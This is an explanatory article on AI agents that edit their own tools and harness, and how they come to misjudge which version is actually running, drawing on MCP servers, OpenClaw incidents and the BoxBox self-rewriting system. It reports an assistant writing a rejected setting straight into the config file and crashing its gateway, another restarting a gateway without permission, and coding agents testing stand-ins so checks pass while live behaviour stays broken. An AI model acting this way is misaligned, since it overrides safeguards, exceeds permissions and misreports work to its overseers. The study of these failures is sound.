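# Stale self-models in AI agents that edit their own tools and scaffolding

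## What it means for an agent to be wrong about its own running tools

An AI agent consists of a language model, which only produces text, and the software that lets it act. This software, which engineers call the harness or the scaffolding, includes the prompts, the tools, the memory, the permissions and the loop that repeatedly calls the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, use a slightly narrower definition. They exclude the environment the agent works on, such as the codebase it is modifying, and divide the rest into eight components. In their example of a research agent that works through a web browser, one component lets the agent search and open pages, another makes it ask before it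 signs in anywhere, and a third holds standing instructions, such as a preference for primary sources.

Agents can now edit much of this software themselves. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) defines this practice as repeatedly revising the harness based on experience while the model stays fixed. An agent that only adds lines to a log has not revised its harness under this definition, though one that learns a reusable procedure may have. Some agents revise their harness in the middle of a task. Live-SWE-agent, one of the systems in the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), starts with little more than a command line, builds its own editing and code-search tools while working on a software issue, and uses them in later steps of the same issue.

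An agent that edits its own tools can be wrong about the result. It may change a tool's file and then act as though the tool had changed, while the old program is still handling its calls. An agent's self-model is what it takes to be true of its own tools, instructions, memory and permissions, judging by its words and actions. The self-model is stale when it matches a version other than the one running. The term implies nothing about consciousness.

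### From text to a tool call

Suppose an agent has a tool that searches a company's documents and returns at most 10 results. The harness sends the model the user's question and a definition of the tool: its name, a plain-language description, and a schema that formally lists the arguments it accepts. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these definitions go into the system message, so the model receives them as text in its input. To search, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and a query. The harness reads the request, runs the search code, and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool.

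Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that when a developer defines a tool, the model receives the schema and the results but never the implementation. An agent with file access can use another tool to open the search tool's code, but it is then reading a file on disk, not inspecting the program that will handle its next search.

### Why an edited file leaves the program as it was

When a program starts, the computer loads its instructions from a file into working memory and runs the loaded copy. Editing the file afterwards changes only the version on disk. The Python documentation's *Modules* chapter states that, for efficiency, the interpreter imports each module (a file of code) only once per session, so a programmer who changes a module must restart the interpreter or explicitly reload the module.

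Activation is the step that turns the stored version into the running version. The simplest kind is a restart. A hot reload loads new code or configuration without stopping the whole program. Some components need neither because the harness starts a new process or re-reads a settings file for every call, so an edit takes effect on the next call. Two files in the same folder can follow different rules, and the agent may not be able to tell from their contents alone which rule applies.

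A reload can also update only part of a running program. Cannon's *importlib*, the reference page for Python's import system, warns that names outside the reloaded module can keep pointing to the old objects, and that existing objects keep the old definition of their class. For example, if the main program copied the search limit into its own variable at startup, reloading the edited search module sets the limit to 50 inside that module but leaves the main program's copy at 10. The next call uses whichever copy it reads. It is therefore safest to define the running version as the code, configuration or text that will handle the agent's next action.

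### One search limit, four versions

The agent now edits the limit in the search tool's file from 10 to 50. Four versions of the tool matter from here on. The stored version is the file as it stands on disk, and the running version is what will handle the next search. The described version is the one that the definitions and instructions in the model's input describe. The remembered version is what the conversation history and the agent's notes record from earlier use. In a simple case, where the search program needs a restart and the harness refreshes its tool definitions some time later, the limit goes through these values:

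| Moment | Stored | Running | Described | Remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After the edit, before the restart | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 and 50 |
| After the restart, with the old definitions | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 and 50 |
| After the harness refreshes the definitions | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 and 50 |

The last column holds two values because the conversation contains both the old lists of ten results and the agent's own edit, and none of that text updates itself. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, stress that tool results in a model's input are snapshots and not live views. In their demonstration, an agent reads a shop's configuration file, where free shipping starts at an order total of 100. The threshold then drops to 50 without the agent seeing the change, and the agent still answers that an order of 60 does not qualify.

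They also define staleness formally. Let $o_i$ be what the agent observed when it read a resource $R$ at step $i$. The observation is stale at a later step $j$ if it is still in the model's input and differs from what reading $R$ would return at step $j$. This definition works well for a shop's configuration, but it can miss an agent's errors about its own tools, because the resource the agent can re-read is usually the file, not the running program. After the edit, re-reading the search file returns 50, so an observation of 50 counts as current even though the program still stops at 10.

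The running version can also be ahead of the stored one. *Dalek* (2026) describes such a case in DeepSeek Harness, where a package that the model defines at runtime exists only in process memory and disappears on restart. Keeping the package requires a separate change to the configuration. An agent that has learned "restart to make changes take effect" would therefore lose its change by restarting.

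### Causal connection and explicit self-models

Computer scientists worked on programs that represent themselves long before language models. In her 1987 conference paper *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*, Pattie Maes called the property that such a representation needs "causal connection". A system has this property when a change in either its internal structures or the thing they represent produces a corresponding change in the other. Her example is a program that steers a robot arm. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. Maes defines a reflective system as one that has this connection to a representation of itself, so it always represents itself accurately and can change itself by changing the representation.

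Maes described when a system's self-representation is easy to keep accurate. Several languages of the time ran on an interpreter written in the language itself, and gave programs access to that same interpreter as their self-representation. The self-representation was also the code running the program, so the two could not diverge. When the self-representation instead consists of statements about the system, the interpreter has to make the system's behaviour match them, and Maes left open how far anyone could build this.

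Language-model agents mostly have the kind of self-model that is harder to keep accurate. Their tool definitions, instruction files and notes describe the harness, and these descriptions stay true only where software keeps them true. When an agent edits a tool, it has in effect changed its record of the tool, but the old version keeps running until the restart. If the old definitions are still in the model's input after the restart, they describe a version that is no longer running.

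One response is to have the system maintain and check an explicit self-model. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) outlines this for autonomous machines such as a Mars rover. The self-model lists each action with its required conditions and expected changes, and a monitor compares the expected changes with the observed ones. If a drive between two waypoints exceeds its time or energy limit, the monitor flags a failure. Once the system confirms that the failure is not a one-off, it marks the description of that action as out of date and looks for another route. The same comparison could catch the mismatch in the search tool if a query had more than ten matches. But the design assumes that all reports reaching the system are correct, and "the file now reads 50" is a correct report about the file rather than the running tool.

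Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, applies the idea to language models and has outside services, rather than the model itself, fill in the authoritative entries. A registry supplies the available tools, signed manifests supply the permissions, and tamper-evident logs supply the history. This seems the right approach, although a registry helps with stale self-models only if it tracks what is running rather than what was last installed. Like the rover paper, Yang's is a design proposal without an implementation.

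### Four different errors

Suppose the agent has raised the search program's result limit from ten to 50 and believes the new version is live, but nobody has restarted the program. The agent searches for contracts with a certain supplier. Thirty exist, but the old code returns ten without an error message, so the agent wrongly concludes that the company has only ten. The agent's report often reveals its mistake about the tool. For example, "I raised the limit to 50 and found ten contracts" shows that it believes the new limit is in effect. The search results can reveal the mistake only if more than ten contracts exist. If there were eight, both versions would return the same eight.

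The opposite error is to believe that the old version is still running when the new one is. For example, a supervising program might restart the search tool while the agent is busy with something else. The agent then keeps splitting each search into narrow queries by year to keep every list of results under ten. This wastes only a few calls, but the same error would do much more harm if the edit had switched a delete command from archiving files to erasing them. If asked for the limit, the agent will usually give the outdated one, which is evidence of the error. Its narrow queries are weaker evidence, because an agent might have other reasons to search by year.

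An agent can also be right about one component and wrong about another. For example, an agent might change the result limit to fifty in a settings file, which the program re-reads at every call, and also rewrite the ranking code, which only takes effect after a restart. When the next search returns fifty results, the agent concludes that "the update is live", but the program is still running the old ranking code. Engineers call this version skew, meaning that connected parts are running different versions at the same time. A general question about "the update" won't reveal the agent's mistake. Revealing it requires a question about the ranking code specifically, or an action whose outcome depends on the ranking.

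Lastly, an agent may know which version is running and still act out of old habit. For example, it may correctly state that the limit is 50 but still split its searches by year, so the error shows only in its actions. The nearest evidence comes from *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which let agents use a service such as a calendar and then changed its interface silently, so that outdated calls still went through without an error. Agents often repeated their earlier call even when the tool definition they were given showed the new form. In one run, the model GLM-5.3-Flash noted that the definition no longer listed the field for an event's duration, but kept the field anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

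That run is not a clear example of habit, because the model may have believed that the service still honoured the old field, which would be a false belief about the running version. These agents also had not edited the tools themselves. The finding that best carries over to agents that do is that, before acting, these agents appealed to their earlier experience about as often when it was out of date as when it was valid. An agent's confident talk about a tool is therefore poor evidence that it has the right version in mind.

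### The error rate

These distinctions lead to a quantity that someone could measure. Let $H$ be the running version and $B$ the version that the agent takes to be running. After an edit, choose $n$ test points, moments at which an experimenter establishes both. The error rate is the share of test points at which the two differ:

$$E = \frac{\text{number of test points with } B \neq H}{n}$$

A measure of how often an agent is wrong about its running tools needs separate error rates for activated edits, where the new version is live, and unactivated edits, where the old version still runs. Suppose there are 100 test points, 80 of them after activated edits. An agent that always assumes its edits are live is wrong only on the other 20, so its combined error rate is 20%. An agent that always assumes the old version is running has a combined error rate of 80%. Neither agent knows which version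 is running, and reversing the mix of edits would reverse their ranking. Separate rates for activated and unactivated edits (0% and 100% for the first agent, 100% and 0% for the second) show that each agent makes the same assumption every time.

When an edit touches several components, $B$ and $H$ need a separate value for each, because a single overall value would hide partial errors. Acting from old habit falls outside $E$, since $B$ equals $H$ and only the action is out of date. An experimenter who inferred $B$ from actions alone would mistake habit for false belief, so the agent's statements and actions need separate records. The experiment has to be designed to collect both without prompting the agent to check its tools.

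No published research measures this rate directly. Yang proposes a benchmark that would compare agents' reports about themselves with externally verified facts, but gives no results. Part of the difficulty may lie with $H$. Gertler and colleagues point out that existing model and agent documentation does not establish which configurations were in effect during a run, or in what order. They compiled a sample entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from public documentation. According to that entry, the product does not itself issue a record of the configuration at the start of a run, and changes during the run can be only partly reconstructed from file differences, session logs and permission events.

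## Editing a tool server that keeps running the old code

Many of an agent's tools run in separate programs, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting them. An MCP server offers the tools, and a client, the program the agent works in, fetches the tool list and forwards the model's calls. After an agent edits a tool, the server may keep running the code it loaded at startup, and the client may keep giving the model a tool list it fetched before the edit.

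### A fix that seemed to have no effect

In March 2026, a circuit designer and a server developer exchanged messages about mckicad, an MCP server that lets an agent draw circuit diagrams for KiCad, an electronics design program. The designer's circuit contained a TL072, a chip that KiCad draws as three units, one for each of its two amplifiers and one for its power pins. When the designer asked for a 5-volt supply on pin 8, which belongs to the third unit, the server put the supply symbol beside the first. The developer changed `sexp_parser.py` so that the server looks up which unit owns a pin before working out the pin's position, and reported that all 293 of the project's tests passed.

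The designer's reply, *Message 007* (Malloy, 2026), reported that the fix was not active. The designer had run the client's reconnect command twice, received the confirmation "Reconnected to mckicad", and redrawn the circuit. The drawing tool returned a success message and counted 22 power symbols, which was the correct number and two more than before. But the two new symbols were at about (320, 117) and (320, 142), close to the first unit at (322, 130) instead of near the third unit at (345, 225), where they belonged. KiCad's electrical rules check found nine errors, including five unconnected pins on the chip.

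The designer also offered the explanation that the command had renewed the connection without making the server load the edited module. In *Message 008* (Malloy, 2026), the developer agreed that the change was on disk but "the running process is still using the old code". The developer recommended restarting the server, then checking that the supply for pin 8 appeared near (345, 225). The developer doesn't mention inspecting the process, and so seems to have reasoned from how Python normally works.

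It is unclear whether the designer and the developer were people or AI agents. They signed as "timbre-phase1-project" and "mckicad-dev", and Ryan Malloy committed their messages to the repository in a folder named "agent-threads". The developer's instructions refer to a Claude Code configuration, so an AI agent probably did at least some of the designer's work, but no message identifies its writer as an AI. The times in the headers are also doubtful, because both are more than an hour later than the commit that added the messages.

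### Reconnecting and restarting

Python avoids importing a module twice by keeping each loaded module in a table named `sys.modules`. The table disappears when the process ends, so a new process reads the edited file.

This would explain how 293 tests could pass while the tool stayed broken. A test run normally starts its own Python process, which loads the edited file. The developer's tests therefore checked the stored version, while the designer's drawing showed how the running version behaved.

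Whether reconnecting starts a new process depends on how the client reaches the server. If someone started the server separately, the client connects to it over HTTP. Closing that connection doesn't stop the process, so reconnecting reaches the same process with the same modules in memory. The other common arrangement is a stdio server, which the client launches itself and communicates with through standard input and output.

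According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code ends a stdio server's process when it disconnects. On macOS and Linux, it sends the server an interrupt signal, then a termination signal if the server is still running 100 milliseconds later, and forces it to stop after another 400 milliseconds. If reconnecting disconnects the server first, it should therefore start a new process with the new code. This conflicts with the developer's advice that reconnecting reuses the existing process even if Claude Code launched the server. Claude Code may have worked differently in March, or mckicad may have been running as a separate HTTP server.

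The same documentation describes a case where the old process does survive. Claude Code plugins can include MCP servers. When a user reloads the plugins, Claude Code keeps the live connection to any plugin server whose configuration is unchanged. An agent that edited the server's code but not its configuration could therefore reload the plugins and still be calling the old program.

### Why the developer advised against a hot reload

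The designer reconnected again and got the same misplaced symbols. In *Label overlap on components + pin-ref fix still inactive* (Malloy, 2026), the designer asked whether the server could detect outdated modules and reload them on reconnection. The developer said there was no safe way to do this because Python's reload function is fragile when modules depend on each other, citing stale references, cached closures and broken type checks.

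A stale reference works like the copied search limit in the previous section. If the drawing module had copied a reference to the pin-lookup function at startup, it would keep calling the old function after the parser module reloaded.

A closure is a function that keeps access to variables from where it was created. At startup, a server might create the function that handles drawing requests as a closure that holds the old pin-lookup function. Reloading the parser does not recreate the handler, so requests would still use the old lookup.

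Type checks can fail after a reload because existing objects keep their old class. If the new code checks whether one of these objects is a pin, the check returns false even though the object hasn't changed. This might at least cause a visible error. If the tool still uses an old reference or closure, it can return a normal-looking result from the old code even after the reload has reported success.

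The developer recommended restarting the server after every code change, most simply by restarting the whole Claude Code session. That is awkward for an agent because it interrupts the agent's own session. This may be why the designer reconnected again after this advice, although the message doesn't include a reason.

### Doubts about the diagnosis

Later messages make the explanation less certain. They can still be read in mckicad's *Untrack docs/agent-threads/ (contains local operator paths)*, the commit that removed the message files from version control. After another update, the designer reported that the new code was running, because the drawing tool's response now included a count of resolved wire collisions. The designer mentioned a reconnect but no server restart, though someone may have restarted the server without saying so.

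The designer then confirmed several more fixes, including one to a function in `sexp_parser.py`, so by then the server must have loaded a version of that file newer than the original pin fix. Yet the designer and the developer both still listed the three-unit chip as an open problem, and the developer, in a final message, called for further investigation. Neither reported running the placement test from *Message 008*.

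The server may have been running the old module at first, with a fix that was also incomplete, or the fix may have been active from the start and failed on this circuit. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, and it fits the later code going live after a reconnect, the fault remaining, and the way Claude Code now handles stdio servers. If it is correct, the designer and the developer made the opposite mistake from the one they diagnosed, believing the old version was running when the new one was.

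A wrong result can mean that a fix isn't running or that the fix itself is faulty. After a later update to mckicad, for example, the developer reported 348 passing tests, but when the designer drew the same circuit, the number of labels fell from 48 to 2 without an error message. This time the new code was running, so restarting the server would not have helped. The code looked up pin positions before placing the components, found nothing, and stored the empty results for later use.

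The count of wire collisions was better evidence, because the designer had not seen it in the old version's responses. A version number reported by the running process would be more direct evidence. The tool's description would probably not have helped with the pin fix, because the fix changed how the server calculated a position, and the designer could make the same request before and after it.

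### Old tool lists in the client

Other edits do change what the model needs to know about a tool. When a client connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of the available tools with their descriptions and argument schemas, then stores the list and passes the definitions to the model. If the client keeps the old list after the server restarts, the server runs the new code but the model still works from the old description.

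Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, had this problem in mid-2026. In the forum post *MCP Server doesn't update*, Mike1111 asked what the "Reload MCP Server" button did if edited tools still did not appear. A staff member explained that the button restarts the server, but that Cursor could keep showing the previously loaded tool list. Switching the server off and on had the same problem. The staff member recommended quitting Cursor completely and reopening it.

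Suppose an agent renames the `max_results` argument of the search tool from the previous section to `limit`. It presses the reload button and the new program starts, but the model still sees the old definition, so it sends `max_results`. If the server rejects unknown arguments, the agent receives an error and can investigate. If the server ignores them, the search runs with the default limit and the agent may not notice. If the agent had added a new tool instead, that tool would be missing from its list, and the agent might wrongly conclude that the server was still running the old code.

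Cursor's staff were initially wrong about which operation refreshed the tool list. In the forum thread *Can't properly reload locally running MCP server*, a user restarted a server running at a local web address, but its new tool did not appear. A staff member suggested either reloading the editor window or quitting and reopening Cursor. The user reported that only quitting and reopening worked. The staff member then confirmed that the tool list carries over when the window reloads, and that remote servers have the same problem. An agent is unlikely to know this in advance, so it would have to check whether the new definition had arrived.

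### The notification that a tool list has changed

An MCP client can update its tool list without a restart. If a server has declared that it announces tool changes, it sends the client a `tools/list_changed` notification when one occurs, and the client requests the list again to get the current definitions. The specification has included this mechanism since November 2024, but it works only if the client acts on the notification.

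The blog post *tools/listChanged Is a Bug, Not a Feature* reports that Claude Code did not at first update its tool list when a server notified it of a change. The server was Dictator, which checks text and code. It initially offers a single setup tool and adds others once setup is complete. Dictator sent the notification, but the new tools did not appear in Claude Code until the user reconnected by hand. Before then, Claude noticed that they were missing and ran the checker from the command line instead.

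A February 2026 update to the post reports that Claude Code had supported the notification since version 2.1.0, but OpenAI's coding agent Codex still did not. The author had submitted a fix to Codex, which the project closed because it accepted code contributions only by invitation. Cursor's staff suggested that Mike1111 try the notification, but still considered a full restart the most reliable option.

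Anthropic's current documentation confirms that Claude Code requests a new tool list when the notification arrives, but it also describes several situations in which the old list remains. If the request fails, Claude Code keeps the previous tools until a later request succeeds. For servers that use the newest version of the protocol, the notifications arrive over a connection that Claude Code holds open. If this connection keeps closing within ten seconds, Claude Code reopens it up to three times and then gives up until the server reconnects. If the connection stays open longer but Claude Code has had to reopen it five times within an hour, Claude Code waits about six hours before trying again. In both cases the model keeps the last list Claude Code fetched, unless the user reconnects the server.

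Claude Code can also save a remote server's tool list from one session to the next. It gives the model the saved list at startup and connects only when the model first calls one of the tools, so the model may write that first call from an outdated definition. This cache is off by default, though Anthropic has been gradually enabling it for some accounts. The reconnect command clears the saved list if the server is connected or has failed. If Claude Code is relying on the cache and has not yet connected, the command connects but keeps the saved list.

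The notification would not have settled the question in the KiCad case. Editing the file does not change the tools offered by a server that is still running its old code, so the server has no change to report. The notification also does not cover a change in a tool's behaviour when its definition stays the same, such as a correction to where the server places a pin.

### How often coding agents test something other than the live path

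The developer of mckicad tested the edited code, while the designer tested the tool through the running server. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides systematic evidence that coding agents often omit the second kind of test. Its benchmark contains 61 programming tasks from 34 software repositories, and each task starts with one request and adds requirements in stages. In one task, an agent adds a menu for creating connected shapes to the drawing program Excalidraw, and must later make the connecting lines follow when a user drags a shape. Automated checks cover every requirement so far and the features that worked before the task began.

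Twelve models, all using Claude Code as the harness, attempted every task under three conditions. They finished 40.3% of the tasks when they received the complete requirements at the start, 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when they also received up to two failure reports at each stage. Of the 733 stages where the agent's first attempt visibly failed and it received a report, only 113 (15.4%) passed all their checks within two revisions.

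The researchers then reviewed all 263 unsuccessful runs from the third condition, using the requests, the agents' actions, the code changes and the test results. In 198 of them (75.3%), the agent had either omitted a relevant check of the path a user would take or tested a substitute, such as a helper function or a stub (a simple stand-in for a real component). In some runs, the agent's test of an internal merge function passed while the live endpoint, the address that receives users' requests, still had the old behaviour.

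The 75.3% is a share of the failures and equals 27% of all 732 runs in that condition. The researchers did not review the successful runs in the same way, so agents may often have skipped these checks there too. The figure therefore shows that poor checking was common among the failures, but not how many of them better checking would have prevented.

Feng and colleagues assigned each of the 263 failures one of eight main causes, none of which covers an old version that was still running. The closest is new code that the public interface never uses, which accounts for 57 failures (21.7%). Restarting the program would not fix a failure of this kind, such as the endpoint with the old behaviour, because the program would still not call the new function. Some failures caused by an old process may be classified under other causes, but the study gives no way to count them.

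The design would probably miss many such cases anyway. The final checks test the stored code in the agent's workspace, so an agent that made a correct edit but never restarted its own test server could still pass. The old process would matter mainly if it misled the agent during the work, for instance if the agent rewrote a correct edit because it seemed to have no effect.

The agents in this study were also editing other people's software, not their own tools, but an agent that edits its own search tool can take the same shortcut. It can run the new search function from the command line, get 50 results and conclude that the tool has changed, while its next tool call still goes to the server process running the old code, which returns ten.

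## OpenClaw: an assistant that changes its own configuration

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computer or server and message through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. A process called the gateway runs all the time, receives the messages, starts the model's turns and handles its tool calls. The gateway's settings, including which model to use and who may message the assistant, are in `openclaw.json`. The assistant can change them by sending the gateway a request or by editing the file directly. If a mistaken change stops the gateway from starting, the assistant goes offline and cannot repair it, whereas mckicad's user lost only one tool when mckicad ran faulty code.

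### How an edit takes effect

According to *Config hot reload* in OpenClaw's current documentation, the gateway watches the configuration file. For each changed setting, it restarts the whole process, hot-reloads the change, or takes no reload action. In the last case, the gateway still updates its copy of the settings in memory, so code that reads the setting later gets the new value.

| Changed setting | Outcome | When the new value takes effect |
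|---|---|---|
| `gateway.port` | Restart | After the gateway restarts |
| `channels.whatsapp.enabled` | Hot reload | After the WhatsApp connection restarts |
| `channels.whatsapp.replyToMode` | No reload action | When the gateway next reads the setting |

The two WhatsApp settings are next to each other in the file, and nothing there shows that they behave differently. When a setting changes, the gateway looks up its name in a list of rules, which plugins can extend, and restarts if no rule matches. The rules also change between versions. In March, *Gateway Restart Behavior* (Cai, 2026) listed changes to plugin entries as requiring a restart. According to OpenClaw's documentation from July, the gateway only reloads the plugins after such a change. An assistant that learned the March rule could wait for a restart that doesn't happen.

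By default, the gateway restarts itself when a change requires it. If the owner turns this off, the gateway still checks each edit, but most changes take effect only after a manual restart. The operating system normally notifies the gateway of a file edit. Without that signal, the gateway may take up to five minutes to detect the edit, and this delay can also mislead the assistant.

A reload can also leave an old value in use. Before version 2026.4.8, new connections kept using outdated login settings after a reload because a closure still held the old values (VulnCheck, *OpenClaw < 2026.4.8*, 2026). Stale closures were one reason mckicad's developer had given for not reloading Python modules.

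### Saved and applied settings

When an assistant sends a change through the gateway, the meaning of the reply depends on the command. According to OpenClaw's *Config RPC (programmatic updates)*, `config.set` confirms only that the gateway has saved the change. For changes that need no restart, `config.patch` replies once the gateway has applied them.

If the gateway saves a patch but fails to apply it, the assistant receives an error. If the assistant then sends the same patch again, the gateway may report success with an empty list of changes and make no further attempt to apply it, because the file already contains the new value. An assistant that takes this reply as confirmation that the patch was applied has a stale self-model.

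The `config.get` command can show whether an edit is still pending. It returns a hash, a short fingerprint, of the configuration the gateway has applied. Until the edit takes effect, this hash differs from the saved version's hash.

Invalid edits can create a longer-lasting mismatch. The gateway rejects invalid changes made through its own commands without saving them. But if the assistant edits the file directly, the invalid text stays on disk while the gateway keeps running on the last configuration it accepted and logs that it skipped the reload. The assistant may not notice the problem until the next restart, when the new process has to read the file.

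In the July version, the gateway would not start if the file contained an unknown setting or a value of the wrong type. It kept a copy of the last configuration it had started with successfully, but restored that copy only when someone ran the repair command, `openclaw doctor --fix`.

The project has since limited what the assistant can change through the gateway. According to a security advisory from GitHub (2026), the assistant's `config.apply` and `config.patch` requests can now alter only a few settings for prompts, models and when it responds to mentions. The advisory covers those two requests, so an assistant with general file access might still be able to edit `openclaw.json` directly.

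### Work already under way

Many changes apply only to work that starts after them. A turn that the gateway accepted before a plugin reload continues with the old plugin, an open terminal keeps its original shell, and an event already being processed finishes with the old code. An assistant that changes a plugin's settings and tests them in the same turn may therefore be testing the old version.

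An assistant that keeps its turn open to wait for new settings may be delaying them. Before replacing a plugin, the gateway waits for work that uses it to finish, and the open turn could be part of that work. If the wait times out, the gateway keeps the old plugin and tries again once the work is done.

There are exceptions. If the connection to a model provider fails during a turn, the gateway can retry with the provider's new address and login details while keeping the same model and conversation. Some withdrawals of permission also apply immediately. When the owner revokes a command on a connected device, the gateway cancels any calls to it that are in progress.

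A restart interrupts the assistant's turn, and OpenClaw changed how it handles this during 2026. In March, Cai observed that the gateway waited about 30 seconds for active work before restarting. The July version of OpenClaw's *Restart recovery* gives a default limit of five minutes for this wait. In OpenClaw's current version, the gateway stops active work promptly and, after startup, sends the assistant a new message with instructions to check the state of files, processes and external actions before repeating anything.

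### A setting in the wrong place

Several users and assistants have published accounts of edits and upgrades that went wrong. We can't estimate an error rate from these accounts, because people write up failures and nobody counted the edits that succeeded. Most accounts also leave out what the assistant believed the gateway was running, though they record what it was actually running.

The clearest record of an assistant's belief comes from *I Broke the Gateway (Twice)*, which an OpenClaw assistant wrote about an incident in February 2026. The assistant's owner, P, had asked it over Telegram to share a link in a WhatsApp group, but OpenClaw did not let a Telegram conversation send WhatsApp messages. After four failed attempts, the assistant found an example in OpenClaw's documentation that lifted this restriction with a setting under `agents.defaults.tools`.

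The assistant submitted the setting twice with `config.patch`, and the gateway rejected it as invalid both times. The assistant then wrote the setting into the file with Python and restarted the gateway, which failed because it did not recognise the setting. P ran the repair command, which removed the setting, but the gateway crashed again about three seconds after it came up, and the setting was back in the file. P then stopped the gateway, deleted the eleven lines by hand and started it again. The assistant looked up the schema only after this, and found that the setting belonged under `tools` at the top level of the file, where it worked.

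The assistant reports that after the rejections it thought "maybe config.patch is being too strict". It therefore believed the gateway supported a setting in a place where the running version did not. This belief was a stale self-model only if the example described an older version. The assistant did not know whether the example was outdated or had always been wrong. It wrote its account afterwards, so the quoted thought is a reconstruction.

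The assistant's explanation for the second crash has less support. The assistant says its own session had cached the bad configuration and caused OpenClaw to write that configuration back, but it cites no log entry. P's remedy does not confirm the explanation either, since stopping the gateway would also have helped if the crash had one of several other causes.

### Upgrades that left the old process running

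Cai describes upgrading OpenClaw to version 2026.3.23-2 with the option `--no-restart`. This put the new code on disk but left the old process running, while the configuration now had to meet the new version's rules. The configuration also contained plugin settings from an older layout, which made the eventual failure harder to understand. The fix was to remove those settings, run the upgrade again and refresh the service so that it launched the installed version.

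Cai's OpenClaw assistant helped reconstruct the timeline for the post. The account does not cover what the assistant believed during the upgrade about which version was running, so it is evidence only about the system.

In *how i took myself offline* (2026), an assistant named Moto reports that at 02:37 on 26 March, a nightly script downloaded 1,266 changes to OpenClaw's code and rebuilt the program, but lacked permission to restart the gateway. The old process kept running for almost eight hours, with errors in its Discord connection about every 35 minutes.

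When the gateway finally restarted at 10:18, the new code identified the old process as a duplicate and killed it. The operating system's service manager was set to restart any gateway that died, so it started another. The two mechanisms kept conflicting, and the gateway restarted about 60 times in 31 minutes before a person noticed that Moto was offline.

Moto wrote that "the gateway was degraded and I didn't know it", which shows that it was unaware of the errors. The quote doesn't show which version Moto thought was running, and Moto may not have considered the question. The old code may not have caused the errors. Moto attributes them to a setting that allowed no reconnection attempts, and nothing in the account suggests that the new code would have handled this setting differently.

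Moto also blames itself for restarting the gateway without permission at 02:01. That restart broke a rule but probably did not cause the failure, because the nightly script would have lacked permission to restart the gateway either way.

OpenClaw's updater now checks for this kind of mismatch. After an upgrade, it compares the version and build reported by the running gateway with the expected ones, and it does not treat a running process alone as success. If the nightly script had used the updater, this check could have revealed the old process soon after 02:37.

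Another safeguard covers the reverse case, when an old copy of OpenClaw runs against a newer configuration. According to OpenClaw's troubleshooting guide from May 2026, each write to the configuration records the version that made it. An older copy can still read the file but will not start, stop or restart the gateway service.

### A conversation that kept its old model

In spring 2026, an OpenClaw user noticed that the gateway was still sending requests to a model provider the user had dropped days earlier. The user had changed the default model in `openclaw.json` and expected the next turn to use it.

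The requests came from the heartbeat, a turn that OpenClaw starts automatically at regular intervals. It ran in a conversation that had begun weeks before, and the gateway had saved that conversation's model in both the session index and the first entry of the transcript. Each heartbeat used the saved model without reading the settings file and cost almost ten cents. After the user moved the transcript aside and deleted the index entry, the next heartbeat started a new session with the new model.

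Restarting the gateway would probably not have helped, because both records were on disk. One gateway can also have several running versions of the same setting. Here, a new conversation would have used the new model while the heartbeat was still using the old one, so a test of what an assistant believes about its model has to specify which conversation is being tested.

The user's bill is good evidence of which provider the gateway was using, but nobody recorded what the assistant believed. The only documented mistake is the user's, and an assistant that checked its model by reading `openclaw.json` would have made the same mistake.

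The project has fixed several faults of this type. *Fix stale runtime model reuse on session reset (#41173)*, by PonyX-lab and jalehman, corrected one in which a session kept using its old model after a reset. Under the current rules in OpenClaw's *Configuration*, a new default model applies to an existing conversation from its next run, unless someone has chosen a model for that conversation. If an assistant changes the default during a conversation that has a chosen model, it will keep running on the chosen model.

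### An edit that triggers itself again

On 13 March 2026, a coding agent called Owen filed a bug report about OpenClaw on behalf of a user, Kenny. SynapseAI's *Bug* (2026), an entry in a database of agent errors, summarises the report. A user asks the assistant to set up a model provider. The assistant writes the settings, which restarts the gateway and cuts off the assistant's turn. The user's message is still in the queue, so after the restart the assistant receives it again, writes the settings again and causes another restart.

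The summary is brief and includes no logs, but the sequence is plausible for that time. Cai's March post lists `config.patch` and `config.apply` as commands that restarted the gateway. In another entry, SynapseAI describes a similar problem on Linux, where restarting the gateway from an assistant's session killed that session and often led to a crash loop.

The record again covers only the system. The assistant may have believed that the old settings were still in force, which would be a stale self-model. It may equally have acted on the message without considering the current settings. Either would produce the same loop. The assistant's transcript could help distinguish the two, depending on whether the first edit was still in it and whether the assistant read the settings before writing them again.

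OpenClaw has since changed several of these steps. Changes to model providers now apply without a restart. If the assistant repeats an edit with `config.patch`, the gateway may detect that nothing has changed and do nothing. If a restart interrupts the assistant, it then receives an instruction to check before repeating its work. This protection works only if the model follows the instruction, and according to OpenClaw's documentation, an action may still happen more than once or not at all.

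## BoxBox and other coding agents that replace their own harness

OpenClaw's assistant mostly changes settings, and a restart cuts it off mid-turn. Some coding agents go further and rewrite the program that runs them, including the loop that calls the model. *BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent do this during a task and then continue with the same conversation and open terminal. The name comes from the radio call that brings a Formula 1 driver in for a pit stop.

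The "harness" is the stored code that the agent can edit, and the "runtime" is the running version of that code. A separate program, the kernel, controls which runtime is active. The kernel is not part of the editable code, so a faulty edit to the harness should not disable the software that has to undo it.

### From the agent's request to the new runtime

The agent starts an update by calling a tool named `boxbox()`, with or without proposing a change. At first, the tool is available only if the agent has done some work since its last review and at least 30 minutes have passed. After the call, the kernel suspends the agent's decision loop, but programs the agent has started, such as a long build, keep running.

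Next, the kernel opens a separate review session with the same language model. The reviewer can read the record of the task and the history of earlier edits, but it may change only the harness, not the project the agent is working on. It can leave the harness as it is, add guidance, or rewrite code. It commits any changes to Git.

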